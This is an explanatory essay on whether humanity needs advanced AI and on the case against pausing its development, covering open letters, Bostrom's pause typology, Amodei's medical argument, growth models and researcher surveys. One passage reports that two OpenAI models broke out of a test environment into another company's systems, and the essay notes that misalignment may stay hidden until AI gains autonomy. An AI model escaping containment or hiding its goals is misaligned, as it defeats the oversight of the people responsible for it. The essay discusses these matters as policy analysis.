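# Is advanced AI necessary for a good future? The case for building it and the arguments against a pause

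## What do these views claim, and what would a pause be?

A handful of companies are trying to build AI that matches and then surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. If they succeed, the gains could be enormous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects cures for all diseases and therapies that restore old people to youthful health. But many experts put the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction at around 10%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal.

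Since 2023, tens of thousands of people, including many AI researchers, have signed appeals to halt the development of advanced AI or to prepare ways to slow it. Some critics of a halt think humanity cannot flourish without advanced AI, some think waiting would do too much harm, and some think a halt would leave the world in more danger than before. People often make these arguments together, but someone can accept one and reject another.

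### The terms

*Transformative AI*, the broadest term, is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever form it takes. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people in nearly all intellectual work, and *superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one in 2026. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend. When alignment fails, the system's goals or behaviour diverge from those intentions, perhaps in ways that stay hidden until the system has more autonomy.

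Writers define superintelligence differently. Bostrom doesn't set a precise threshold because his arguments don't depend on one, but a ban does. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit behind two of the best-known appeals, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement* defines it as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at *all* cognitive tasks. A system that beat every human at two thirds of these tasks but did badly at the rest would meet the first definition but not the second.

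### Three claims

The *necessity claim* is that a good future for humanity requires advanced AI at some point. The *urgency claim* adds that humanity needs it by some year, or as soon as possible. The claim that a pause would do net harm is about a policy, and means that the pause's good and bad effects together would leave the world worse off than continued development would.

People can take three basic stances on advanced AI: humanity doesn't need it, needs it eventually, or needs it soon. Each is consistent with either supporting or opposing a pause.

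Someone can support a ban on advanced AI and still want superintelligence built eventually. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who have long warned about AI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would drive humanity extinct if anyone built it with methods and understanding remotely like today's. They want states to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. Yet Bostrom observes that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay, and their own writing supports his reading. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an answer on the book's website, they write that alignment does not look fundamentally unsolvable to them, though they think it is far beyond the people now working on it.

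They argue, roughly, that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would also be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody would have a reliable way to check its answer. Researchers who find alignment too hard are tempted to hand it to an AI anyway. In their view, humans already have roughly the right motives, so biotechnologists might make some humans smarter, a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. These smarter people might avoid the alchemists' mistake of falling for their own clever-sounding ideas. Given years or decades, a large number of them might figure out how to build an aligned and stable superintelligence.

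Yudkowsky and Soares call the human enhancement plan very uncertain, and they want humanity to explore several other options that don't involve AI. They also insist that the plan can't proceed during the current AI race, so the AI companies have to shut down first. Yudkowsky and Soares will gladly work with people who support the shutdown but dislike human enhancement.

They plainly reject the idea that building superintelligence is urgent, but it isn't clear whether they hold the necessity claim. Wanting superintelligence one day, if someone can make it safe, is weaker than thinking that a good future requires it, and their answer is mostly about how people might build it safely.

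Bostrom's view is nearly the opposite of theirs. Counting only the interests of people now alive, he argues that their life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, since otherwise almost all of them will die within decades. But he doesn't oppose every pause. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," means moving quickly to the point where AGI is possible, then perhaps waiting a short while before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and he does not recommend any particular policy.

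Other people want a ban because they see no need for superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who both call it "completely unnecessary". But Moore also wants developers to build powerful AI tools quickly, to help cure diseases, while leaving autonomous smarter-than-human machines alone. Anyone who says that humanity needs advanced AI therefore has to specify which kind, because the claim could be true of transformative AI in the broad sense but false of superintelligence.

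Finally, a person could agree with Harari about all of this and still oppose a pause because it wouldn't work. Bostrom gives possible grounds for this view by listing fourteen ways in which a pause, or the effort to bring one about, could backfire, not counting the delay in getting AI's benefits. Work might move underground or to less scrupulous developers. A military exemption might shift it out of public view. Algorithms and computing power might accumulate during the pause (an *overhang*) and cause a sudden jump when it ended. Only two of the fourteen depend mainly on the value of more advanced AI: it could have reduced other dangers in the meantime, and a pause might become permanent and forfeit its promise. Most of the rest should worry even someone who would be content never to see a superintelligence. Five of them concern campaigning for a pause, which may radicalise people or provoke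 the industry into uniting against it, so they could happen even without a pause.

### What people have asked for

A *pause* is a deliberate, temporary halt to developing or deploying frontier AI by one or more companies or governments. A *prohibition* has no end date, or ends only when stated conditions hold. News reports conflate the two with each other and with a third request, for the means to slow down later. Three appeals with different demands have shaped the public argument.

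In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Training is the stage at which a model gains its abilities by processing large amounts of data. The letter did not ask labs to stop using or selling existing models, and it stated that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

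The signatories asked for a pause of at least six months and named no maximum. They also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Read strictly, that condition has no time limit, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with a six-month halt. The letter also held out the prospect of a "long AI summer" in which people would enjoy the systems they already had and adapt to them, so it was not hostile to AI. By 5 May 2023 it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Harari and Soares. Two years later, Soares wanted a much longer halt.

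The Future of Life Institute released the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only with broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and with strong public buy-in. The institute later reported almost 65,000 signatures.

The sentence contains no date and does not specify who would decide when a consensus is broad enough or buy-in strong enough, so the signatories can disagree about what they signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The wording fits both readings, since the prohibition would be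 short if researchers solved alignment next year and the public approved, but permanent if they never solved it. The signatories also differ on whether superintelligence is necessary. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI scientists, speaks of what people must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which is hard to reconcile with Harari's view that nobody needs it.

The 2025 statement is narrower than the 2023 letter in one respect. A company could comply with the statement and keep training larger models as long as none was superintelligent, though it would be hard to know this in advance. The 2023 letter set its limit at GPT-4, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6.

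The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" was published on 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The blogger thezvi reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, with the names of 1,224 signatories who work at frontier companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. They argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

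That is neither a pause nor a ban. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories are not asking any company to slow down now. She quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". The headline of 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) would, on its own, have given readers a different impression.

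The request is modest enough to attract people who agree on little else, including four signatories from OpenAI. Leo Gao thinks that survival requires a coordinated slowdown. Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon urgently want one, or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball says he doesn't know whether or when a slowdown will be necessary. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposes stopping and promises to fight any pause that threatens to become permanent. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares had earlier advised governments against merely keeping open the option of shutting down AI research later. They consider such a half-step inadequate because they think the situation is already out of hand.

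*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme for frontier developers that, unlike the three appeals, ties a halt to the results of evaluations, which are tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AGI labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Under such a rule, a person has to decide which findings would justify a pause, but needn't decide today whether a pause is a good idea.

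### Who stops, and what ends it

Bostrom sorts pauses by who imposes them.

- **A leading developer spends its lead.** A company that is ahead when AGI becomes possible uses some or all of its advantage to take extra precautions. This needs no regulator, and it ends by itself once a competitor catches up, unless the competitor agrees to stop too. Bostrom finds this form relatively attractive.
- **A government imposes a moratorium.** The halt can last longer, and the risks of bureaucracy, of a shift to military work and of a coup from within government all rise. Bostrom thinks the origin matters: a moratorium that technocrats design for practical reasons is less likely to outstay its purpose than one that grows out of a mass movement against AI. A government could instead allow AGI only when it meets safety standards, which might be better in theory, but officials would struggle to write the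 criteria precisely enough.
- **States agree on a prohibition.** If it covers all new frontier systems and inspectors can verify it, it might avoid the military loophole. But tight global enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue, so the ban could harden into permanent relinquishment, and the enforcement machinery could itself drift toward totalitarianism. With loose enforcement, the work would go on in secret or in the least cooperative countries.

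An objection that is serious for one kind of pause can be nearly irrelevant to another. The objection that a pause lets rivals overtake counts heavily against a moratorium in a single country and against a treaty that leaves out major states, but it has little force against a leading company that stops only until a rival catches up. The worry that a pause would become permanent is weakest for a company that pauses alone and strongest for a well-enforced treaty. The company's pause, however, may be too short to be of much use. Bostrom thinks it is unclear who is ahead at present, and he estimates any lead at a few months.

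A pause could also take an intermediate form. Bostrom imagines American and Chinese projects that are about equally advanced as dangerous systems come within reach, so neither could pause alone without falling behind. The two sides might then both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle. The fixed term greatly weakens the worry that a pause would become permanent, but one side might still cheat.

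## Why might a good future need advanced AI?

Supporters of advanced AI point to what it could do for health, prosperity and the growth of knowledge. To argue that it is necessary, they must also identify something essential to a good future and give a reason to think people would never get it with ordinary tools. Most of the well-known arguments explain the benefits much better than they explain why ordinary tools would never be enough.

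### The medical argument

Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before AI, has made the medical argument in the most detail. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he asks what could happen in the five to ten years after someone builds "powerful AI", which is a higher bar than AGI. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that can use a computer as a remote worker does, work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and direct robots or laboratory equipment. Its owner could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

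Amodei expects the effect of such a system to fall somewhere between transforming the world in days and adding very little. Drawing on economics, he argues that extra intelligence is useless where something else is scarce, just as an air force with no planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot. The possible limits he lists are the speed of the physical world (cells take days to grow, for example), a lack of good data, the unpredictability of very complex systems, the need for people's cooperation and the constraints of their laws, and the laws of physics. Over time, intelligence can find ways around some of these limits, for instance by inventing an experiment in a dish that replaces one in live animals.

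For biology, the argument then runs as follows.

1. A small number of discoveries drive most progress. Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living systems or to intervene in them precisely, and that these account for more than half of all progress in the field.
2. More and better thinking would produce such discoveries faster. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill. Many came later than they could have: biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. And successful projects were often small ones that nobody had thought promising.
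3. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI researchers could pursue many at once. Amodei guesses that they could make them at least ten times as fast.
4. Five to ten years at ten times the speed gives 50 to 100 years of progress. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

Amodei expects the results to include prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a 95% reduction in cancer deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's disease and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan to 150. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes him as saying that another doubling would be "on trend", since life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century. The lifespan prediction is probably the weakest of the four, because the earlier doubling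 came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, and Amodei concedes that slowing ageing would take quite different treatments.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that better thinking would speed up discovery, and the evidence for that claim is only suggestive. Scientists who make one big discovery also attract money and gifted students, which helps them make another. CRISPR is a striking example of a missed connection, but nobody has counted the discoveries that had to wait for a new instrument or a large body of data. Amodei presents the tenfold figure as a guess, and it could also be too low. He assumes that systems far beyond human level would add fairly little once experiments became the bottleneck, but much smarter systems might invent much faster ways to experiment.

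Even if he is right about all of it, his argument doesn't establish that a good future needs advanced AI, because he measures AI's benefits by the progress that human biologists would make on their own in 50 to 100 years. On his account, people would get there without AI, only later. He says so explicitly about mental illness, guessing that scientists were on track to cure or prevent most of it within a century even without AI.

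A cure for Alzheimer's disease in 2035 could help people who have it now, but a cure in 2100 would come too late for them. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. The medical argument therefore supports the urgency claim, though how strongly it does so depends on whose lives count and how dangerous it is to hurry.

### What AI has done for medicine so far

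The best-established contribution is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's 3D shape from its amino acid sequence. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biologists use its predictions widely, but knowing a protein's shape is only an early step in the long process of developing a drug.

By mid-2026, the furthest an AI-designed drug had clearly got was a small trial. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target protein for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks that protein. The trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, enrolled 71 patients in China for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo lost about 20. Shimabukuro (2026), who wrote with help from ChatGPT, calls this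 the most important clinical milestone so far and exactly the kind of evidence that Amodei's thesis needs. He also quotes the trial report's statement that "few novel AI-discovered or AI-designed drugs have reached human clinical trials". Each group in the trial had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger and longer trial could easily give a different result.

Other results have been mixed. In August 2025, James Collins's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that generative AI had helped them design two antibiotics, which killed drug-resistant gonorrhoea and MRSA bacteria in the laboratory and worked in mice. In May 2025, the company Recursion dropped REC-994, a leading candidate from its machine-learning programme, when longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

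*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that across the industry, 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, compared with roughly half of drugs historically. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, close to the usual rate, though the sample was very small. If the pattern holds, AI has become good at designing safe molecules with drug-like properties but is not yet noticeably better than people at understanding disease, the ability Amodei's argument depends on.

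Claims that AI systems have made discoveries are harder to judge. In February 2025, Google announced an "AI co-scientist" built on its Gemini model. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days it produced the explanation his team had reached after years of work but had not yet published. *New Scientist* then reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the team that contained a key piece of the answer. Penadés said everything was already in print, but in separate bits. Amodei thinks biologists failed to put such scattered bits together in the case of CRISPR, so the episode gives his argument some support. It doesn't show that the system could have found the answer without people who had done the experiments and knew which question to ask.

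### Could narrower tools do the job?

AlphaFold can't write an essay, run a company or break into a computer network. If tools like it can deliver the cures, humanity could have them without superintelligence. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore takes roughly this position.

Amodei replies that using AI only to analyse data would miss most of the opportunity. He calls AlphaFold a proof of principle from a narrow tool in a narrow domain. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that chooses the questions, designs the experiments, tells people or robots to run them and invents new methods. He says the most common misconception about his view is that he means a tool for analysing data.

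Narrow AI tools do have limits. AlphaFold depended on a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had taken about fifty years to fill, and on a clear test of whether a prediction was right. Most of biology has neither; for example, nobody has a comparable archive showing what happens to a whole human body when a drug blocks a given protein.

But AI can also be something between a narrow tool and a country of geniuses. Insilico's systems chose the target as well as the molecule, which already goes beyond analysing someone else's data. People can build more archives and direct the research themselves, while general models at about the 2026 level read papers, write code and plan experiments. This would probably be slower than using a virtual biologist, but nobody knows by how much, because nobody has built one. Narrow tools also carry risks, since software that designs helpful proteins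 might help someone design harmful ones.

### Trials, regulators and time

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has personal reasons to hope that Amodei is right. At 20 she learned that she carried a mutation with a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers, and she went into AI partly to help detect cancer. Yet she wants AI to slow down. Her June 2026 essay in The Atlantic is titled *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she expects AI to help research but not to cure cancer soon enough to outweigh the dangers of rushing. Cancer researchers have to wait for trials, work with limited biological data and respect ethical limits on experimenting with people, while a chess program can play itself millions of times overnight.

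Suppose it takes five years to find a drug and seven and a half to test it (these numbers are made up but realistic). If AI made the search ten times as fast, the total would fall from twelve and a half years to eight, or by about a third. But the number of drugs might still grow tenfold if there were enough patients, trial sites and money to test them. Patients twenty years from now could then be far better off, even though each drug still took eight years to develop.

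In 2024, Amodei argued that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a large study. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life. Treatments that work very well move faster. For example, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. If AI finds better drugs, their trials should be smaller. This argument is reasonable, but a treatment that slows ageing would still need years of follow-up to confirm that it works.

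By June 2026 he was more worried about the bottleneck. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline, and predicts that without reform AI will "jam or overload" it. He wants regulators to prepare standards for accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests, past patients' data in place of some control groups, and early biological signs of benefit in place of long waits. Several of these reforms would also speed up drugs that people discover without AI. To the extent that institutions are the constraint, changing them partly substitutes for building more powerful AI.

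His view of AI's own pace has changed more. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, describes his earlier essay as a picture of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that September, repeats that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, but calls for companies to improve their models more slowly, though not to stop training them. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. So the person who has made the medical argument most fully doesn't think it rules out a delay.

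### The abundance argument

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has argued that cheap intelligence would make nearly everything else cheap. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he argues that prices would fall if AI did more of the work, because labour is a large part of the cost of most goods at every stage of production. Since wages might fall too, he proposes taxing large companies and land and paying the proceeds to every adult. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he describes intelligence and energy as the two long-standing limits on human progress and expects both to become abundant in the 2030s. He thinks that with both, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else.

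In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that human intelligence improves almost every outcome people care about, from health to income, and that AI can give everyone more of it. Andreessen and Casado (2023), in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, say that AI can "make everything we care about better". Shin (2023) describes the result as a utopia of shared wealth and super productivity. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, argues that intelligence and energy reinforce each other: smarter machines find cheaper energy, cheap energy runs more machines, and the cost of meeting human needs keeps falling.

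In the manifesto, Andreessen also writes that medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). He concludes, in his best-known line on delay, that "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (Fortune, 2023), and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder.

Andreessen is right that delaying a technology that would save lives has victims, even though nobody can name them. A government that counts only the accidents it prevents will therefore be too cautious. But "any deceleration" is far too broad, because slowing down a video generator kills nobody. Another Fortune article (2023) asks whether anyone is seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and asks about the lives that AI could end. Andreessen counts only the lives lost to delay. If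 a delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe, it also saves lives in expectation, so one has to estimate both numbers to know which is larger, and calling delay murder doesn't help with that. Like the medical argument, this one is about how soon people get the benefits, so it can't show that they are unobtainable without advanced AI.

But Amodei's figures suggest that abundance doesn't require advanced AI. Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. Americans produce that much with existing technology, so a poor country could in principle become more than 30 times richer without any new inventions. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year for long stretches of the late 20th century as they caught up. Corruption and weak institutions are among the obstacles holding other countries back, and Amodei is less confident that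 AI can fix these than that it can invent new technology. He also sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, which most people would want in a good future, and he worries about its use for propaganda and surveillance.

Raising everyone to American living standards with today's technology would strain energy supplies and the climate, and AI could well make it cheaper and cleaner. If a good future means that everyone lives about as well as people in rich countries do now, advanced AI is one of several ways to help get there. The case for needing AI is stronger if a good future requires material comfort far beyond anything now known, but anyone making that case has to explain why a future with less comfort wouldn't be good. Wealth doesn't guarantee a good life, and Altman himself notes in *The Intelligence Age* (2024) that there are plenty of miserable rich people.

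### The stagnation argument

A recurring reply is that people would reach the same place without AI, only more slowly. The stagnation argument is the best attempt to show that they wouldn't.

Only one farmer can use a tractor at a time, but any number can use the same method of crop rotation. Living standards therefore depend on the total stock of ideas. In many growth models, people add to that stock by looking for new ideas, so a larger population finds more of them. Economists had usually assumed that the population would grow or hold steady. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out what happens if it shrinks.

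In a simple version of his model, let $A$ be the stock of ideas and $N$ the number of people. Income per person rises in proportion to $A$. The growth rate of ideas is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha N A^{-\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant and $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows. There is good evidence that they do become harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

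If the population grows at a steady rate, so do living standards in the long run. If it stays constant, living standards keep rising without limit, though ever more slowly. But if it shrinks by a fraction $\eta$ every year, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling:

$$A^{*} = A_0\left(1+\frac{\beta g_0}{\eta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $A_0$ is today's stock of ideas and $g_0$ is its current growth rate. If $g_0$ is 2% a year, the population shrinks by 1% a year and $\beta = 3$, a value in line with the evidence on how fast ideas are getting harder to find, the ceiling is about 1.9 times today's level. Living standards would never quite double, while the population would shrink toward zero. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result. He also finds that if a society waits too long to adopt good policies on research and family size, even the best policies may no longer let it escape this outcome.

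A decline of 1% a year is plausible, since it is roughly what would follow if women everywhere averaged about 1.5 children, as they already do in much of Europe. But the world population as a whole isn't about to shrink that fast. In its 2024 projections, the United Nations put it at 8.2 billion and expected it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to about 10.2 billion by 2100. Fertility was already below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman in more than half of all countries.

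These projections make population decline a weaker defence of the medical argument. For the rest of this century, more people would be available to do research than today, and the pool of trained researchers could grow faster still as India and Africa become richer. Even a population that started shrinking by 1% a year tomorrow would eventually do as much research in total as a constant population does in 100 years, because the yearly amounts add up to 100 times the first year's. This is about the amount of biology that Amodei wants to compress into a decade. Population decline threatens the discoveries people might have made after that.

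Machines could remove the ceiling, because the number of computers doesn't depend on birth rates. Jones mentions automation and AI as a possible escape, alongside a fall in death rates and the eventual spread of groups that have more children. How capable the machines would have to be depends on how well they can substitute for people. Suppose they do 20% of the work of research, and that doubling the computing power used for research raises output by the same percentage whether humans are plentiful or scarce. Then that computing power would have to grow by only about 4% a year to offset a 1% annual decline in people, which would require neither AGI nor superintelligence.

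But some essential research tasks might be beyond the machines. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that when every task matters, the ones that are hardest to improve limit growth. In that case, the shrinking number of humans would hold back growth, and only AI that could do *all* of the research would restore it. This version of the argument comes close to showing that humanity eventually needs something like AGI.

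The argument from population decline is the best one for the claim that advanced AI is necessary, but it depends on further assumptions. Birth rates have to stay low for centuries, despite policies, cultural change and longer lives. A plateau at nearly twice today's living standards also has to count as a failure. Many people would dispute that, though a stalled civilisation might remain exposed to disasters that better technology could prevent. If the main problem is the shrinking population itself, machine researchers wouldn't solve it, because they would keep raising living standards for fewer and fewer people. The argument also gives no reason to hurry, since the decline it describes becomes substantial only in the next century.

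### Autonomy, work and meaning

All of this treats a good future as one with better health, more wealth and more knowledge. Someone who thinks a good life also consists partly of making one's own decisions and doing work that matters to others may worry that advanced AI would provide those benefits but take away some of that independence and meaningful work. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future, an Elon University project, suggests asking of any AI enhancement how it might "quietly rob me of access to my most cherished human experiences". In this contributor's view, friendship and forgiveness depend on being slow and small in scale.

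Amodei doubts that people need to be the best at something to find it meaningful. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't seem to bother them much. He spends time swimming and playing video games without caring that someone else is far better. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people could still spend years on difficult projects after AI had made those projects economically pointless. Hunter-gatherers might have wrongly thought that life without hunting would be empty.

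This works well for hobbies but less well for work. A nurse or an engineer may not mind that someone else is better at the job, but would mind if nobody needed them to do it. Amodei himself finds the economic side harder. He argues that people would do well for a while from the parts of each job that AI couldn't do, but that AI would eventually become so cheap and capable that the present economic system would stop making sense. He doesn't know what would replace it. By June 2026 he was calling lasting job displacement "undesirable and dangerous". He ranked the need for meaning, purpose and agency above the need for income, but remained very optimistic that people can live lives of deep purpose.

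Losing control over one's life could be harder to remedy than losing work. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states and economies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, people could lose their influence little by little, without any AI system going rogue or anyone deciding that it should happen. Even a generous basic income wouldn't prevent this, because recipients would depend on the goodwill of whoever pays it.

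The objection is that some kinds of advanced AI might deprive people of things that a good future also needs. It doesn't refute the stagnation argument or make a cure for Alzheimer's less valuable. It applies most to systems that replace human judgement across the whole economy, and hardly at all to a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The speed at which advanced AI arrives also matters. Amodei thinks policy can't give people a sense of purpose and can at best slow job loss, so that society has time to work out what people should strive for. A slower arrival of advanced AI would also provide some of that time.

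## How many people hold these views, and how soon do they want advanced AI?

Nobody knows how many people think a good future needs advanced AI, because pollsters don't appear to have asked a representative sample. They have asked whether AI will do more good than harm, when it will outperform humans, how fast it should advance and whether developers should stop. The answers are only loosely related to the necessity claim, because someone can expect AI to do a great deal of good and still think people would manage fine without it.

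Dates for advanced AI are also easy to confuse. A *forecast* is a claim about when it will arrive, a *preference* is a view about when it should arrive, and a *deadline* is a claim that people need it by a certain time, with some reason why later would be too late. The same person could expect AGI in 2030, prefer to wait until 2050 so that researchers have time to work on alignment, and think humanity needs it by 2200. Most published dates are forecasts, and readers can easily mistake a confident forecast for a wish or a warning.

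### Should humanity ever build it, and when?

Two exercises have collected views on questions close to the necessity and urgency claims. In 2023, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, thought online arguments about AI had become too tribal, so he made a chart of twelve claims called "AI Views Snapshots" and invited people to post their probability for each. One claim is "It would be an unprecedentedly huge tragedy if we never built STEM+ AI." By *STEM+ AI* he means AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, whatever else it can do.

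This claim differs slightly from the necessity claim, because a loss can be a tragedy without ruining what is left. It is also about *never* building such AI, so someone who wants to wait two hundred years can agree with it as readily as someone who wants such AI next year.

The respondents chose to take part, and many already spent their time arguing about AI risk, so an average of their answers would mean very little. The range is more informative. One respondent thought that never building such AI would condemn everyone who will ever live to an early death, because the body can fail in too many ways for human doctors to master. Another put the probability of a huge tragedy somewhere between less than 1% and 40%, leaving the distant future aside. This respondent thought people would muddle along and that slower AI would be like the slowing of nuclear technology, which was bad but not catastrophic.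 Over the long run, though, the same respondent did expect a huge tragedy, mainly because humanity would go on facing other dangers.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) applied Bensinger's definition to the term "AGI" and asked AI experts, "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" Respondents could choose never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded.

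The safety researchers mostly wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided. Field reports that "36" of them, presumably 36%, preferred rapid development. Field found little agreement within or between professions.

These groups are very small. Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% were safety researchers. No whole number of people out of 111 comes to 9.3%, but all three shares fit a total of 86, probably because some people dropped out before reaching the question about their job. That would make 57 academics, 14 people in industry and 8 safety researchers, and the 36% would be five of the 14 people in industry. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that paid for the survey. These results are not a sound basis for estimating what share of AI experts want AGI soon.

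The answers are more useful for showing how views on timing relate to other beliefs about AI. Field also asked how far people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The average was 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it. People who preferred an earlier date also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Field describes two outlooks, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent.

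So people who disagree about when to build AGI may mostly be disagreeing about how dangerous it is, rather than about how badly humanity needs it. The survey can't settle this. None of its nine statements about AI were about curing diseases or ending poverty, so Field couldn't check whether people who expect larger benefits want AGI sooner. Eagerness for AGI could also lead people to believe it will be easy to switch off, rather than the other way around. And a person who answers "never" might still believe that humanity needs AGI, but think it would not survive building it.

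### What pace do AI researchers want?

Much larger surveys have asked researchers about speed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey that the research project AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited, had all recently published at one of six leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked them what speed of worldwide AI progress until 2028 would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future".

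| Preferred pace, October 2023 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Researchers were almost evenly divided, with 35% wanting slower progress and 39% wanting faster progress. Only about a fifth wanted it to be much slower or much faster. If many had believed that humanity urgently needs advanced AI, more than 16% would probably have chosen "much faster", although some may have believed this and still thought haste was too risky.

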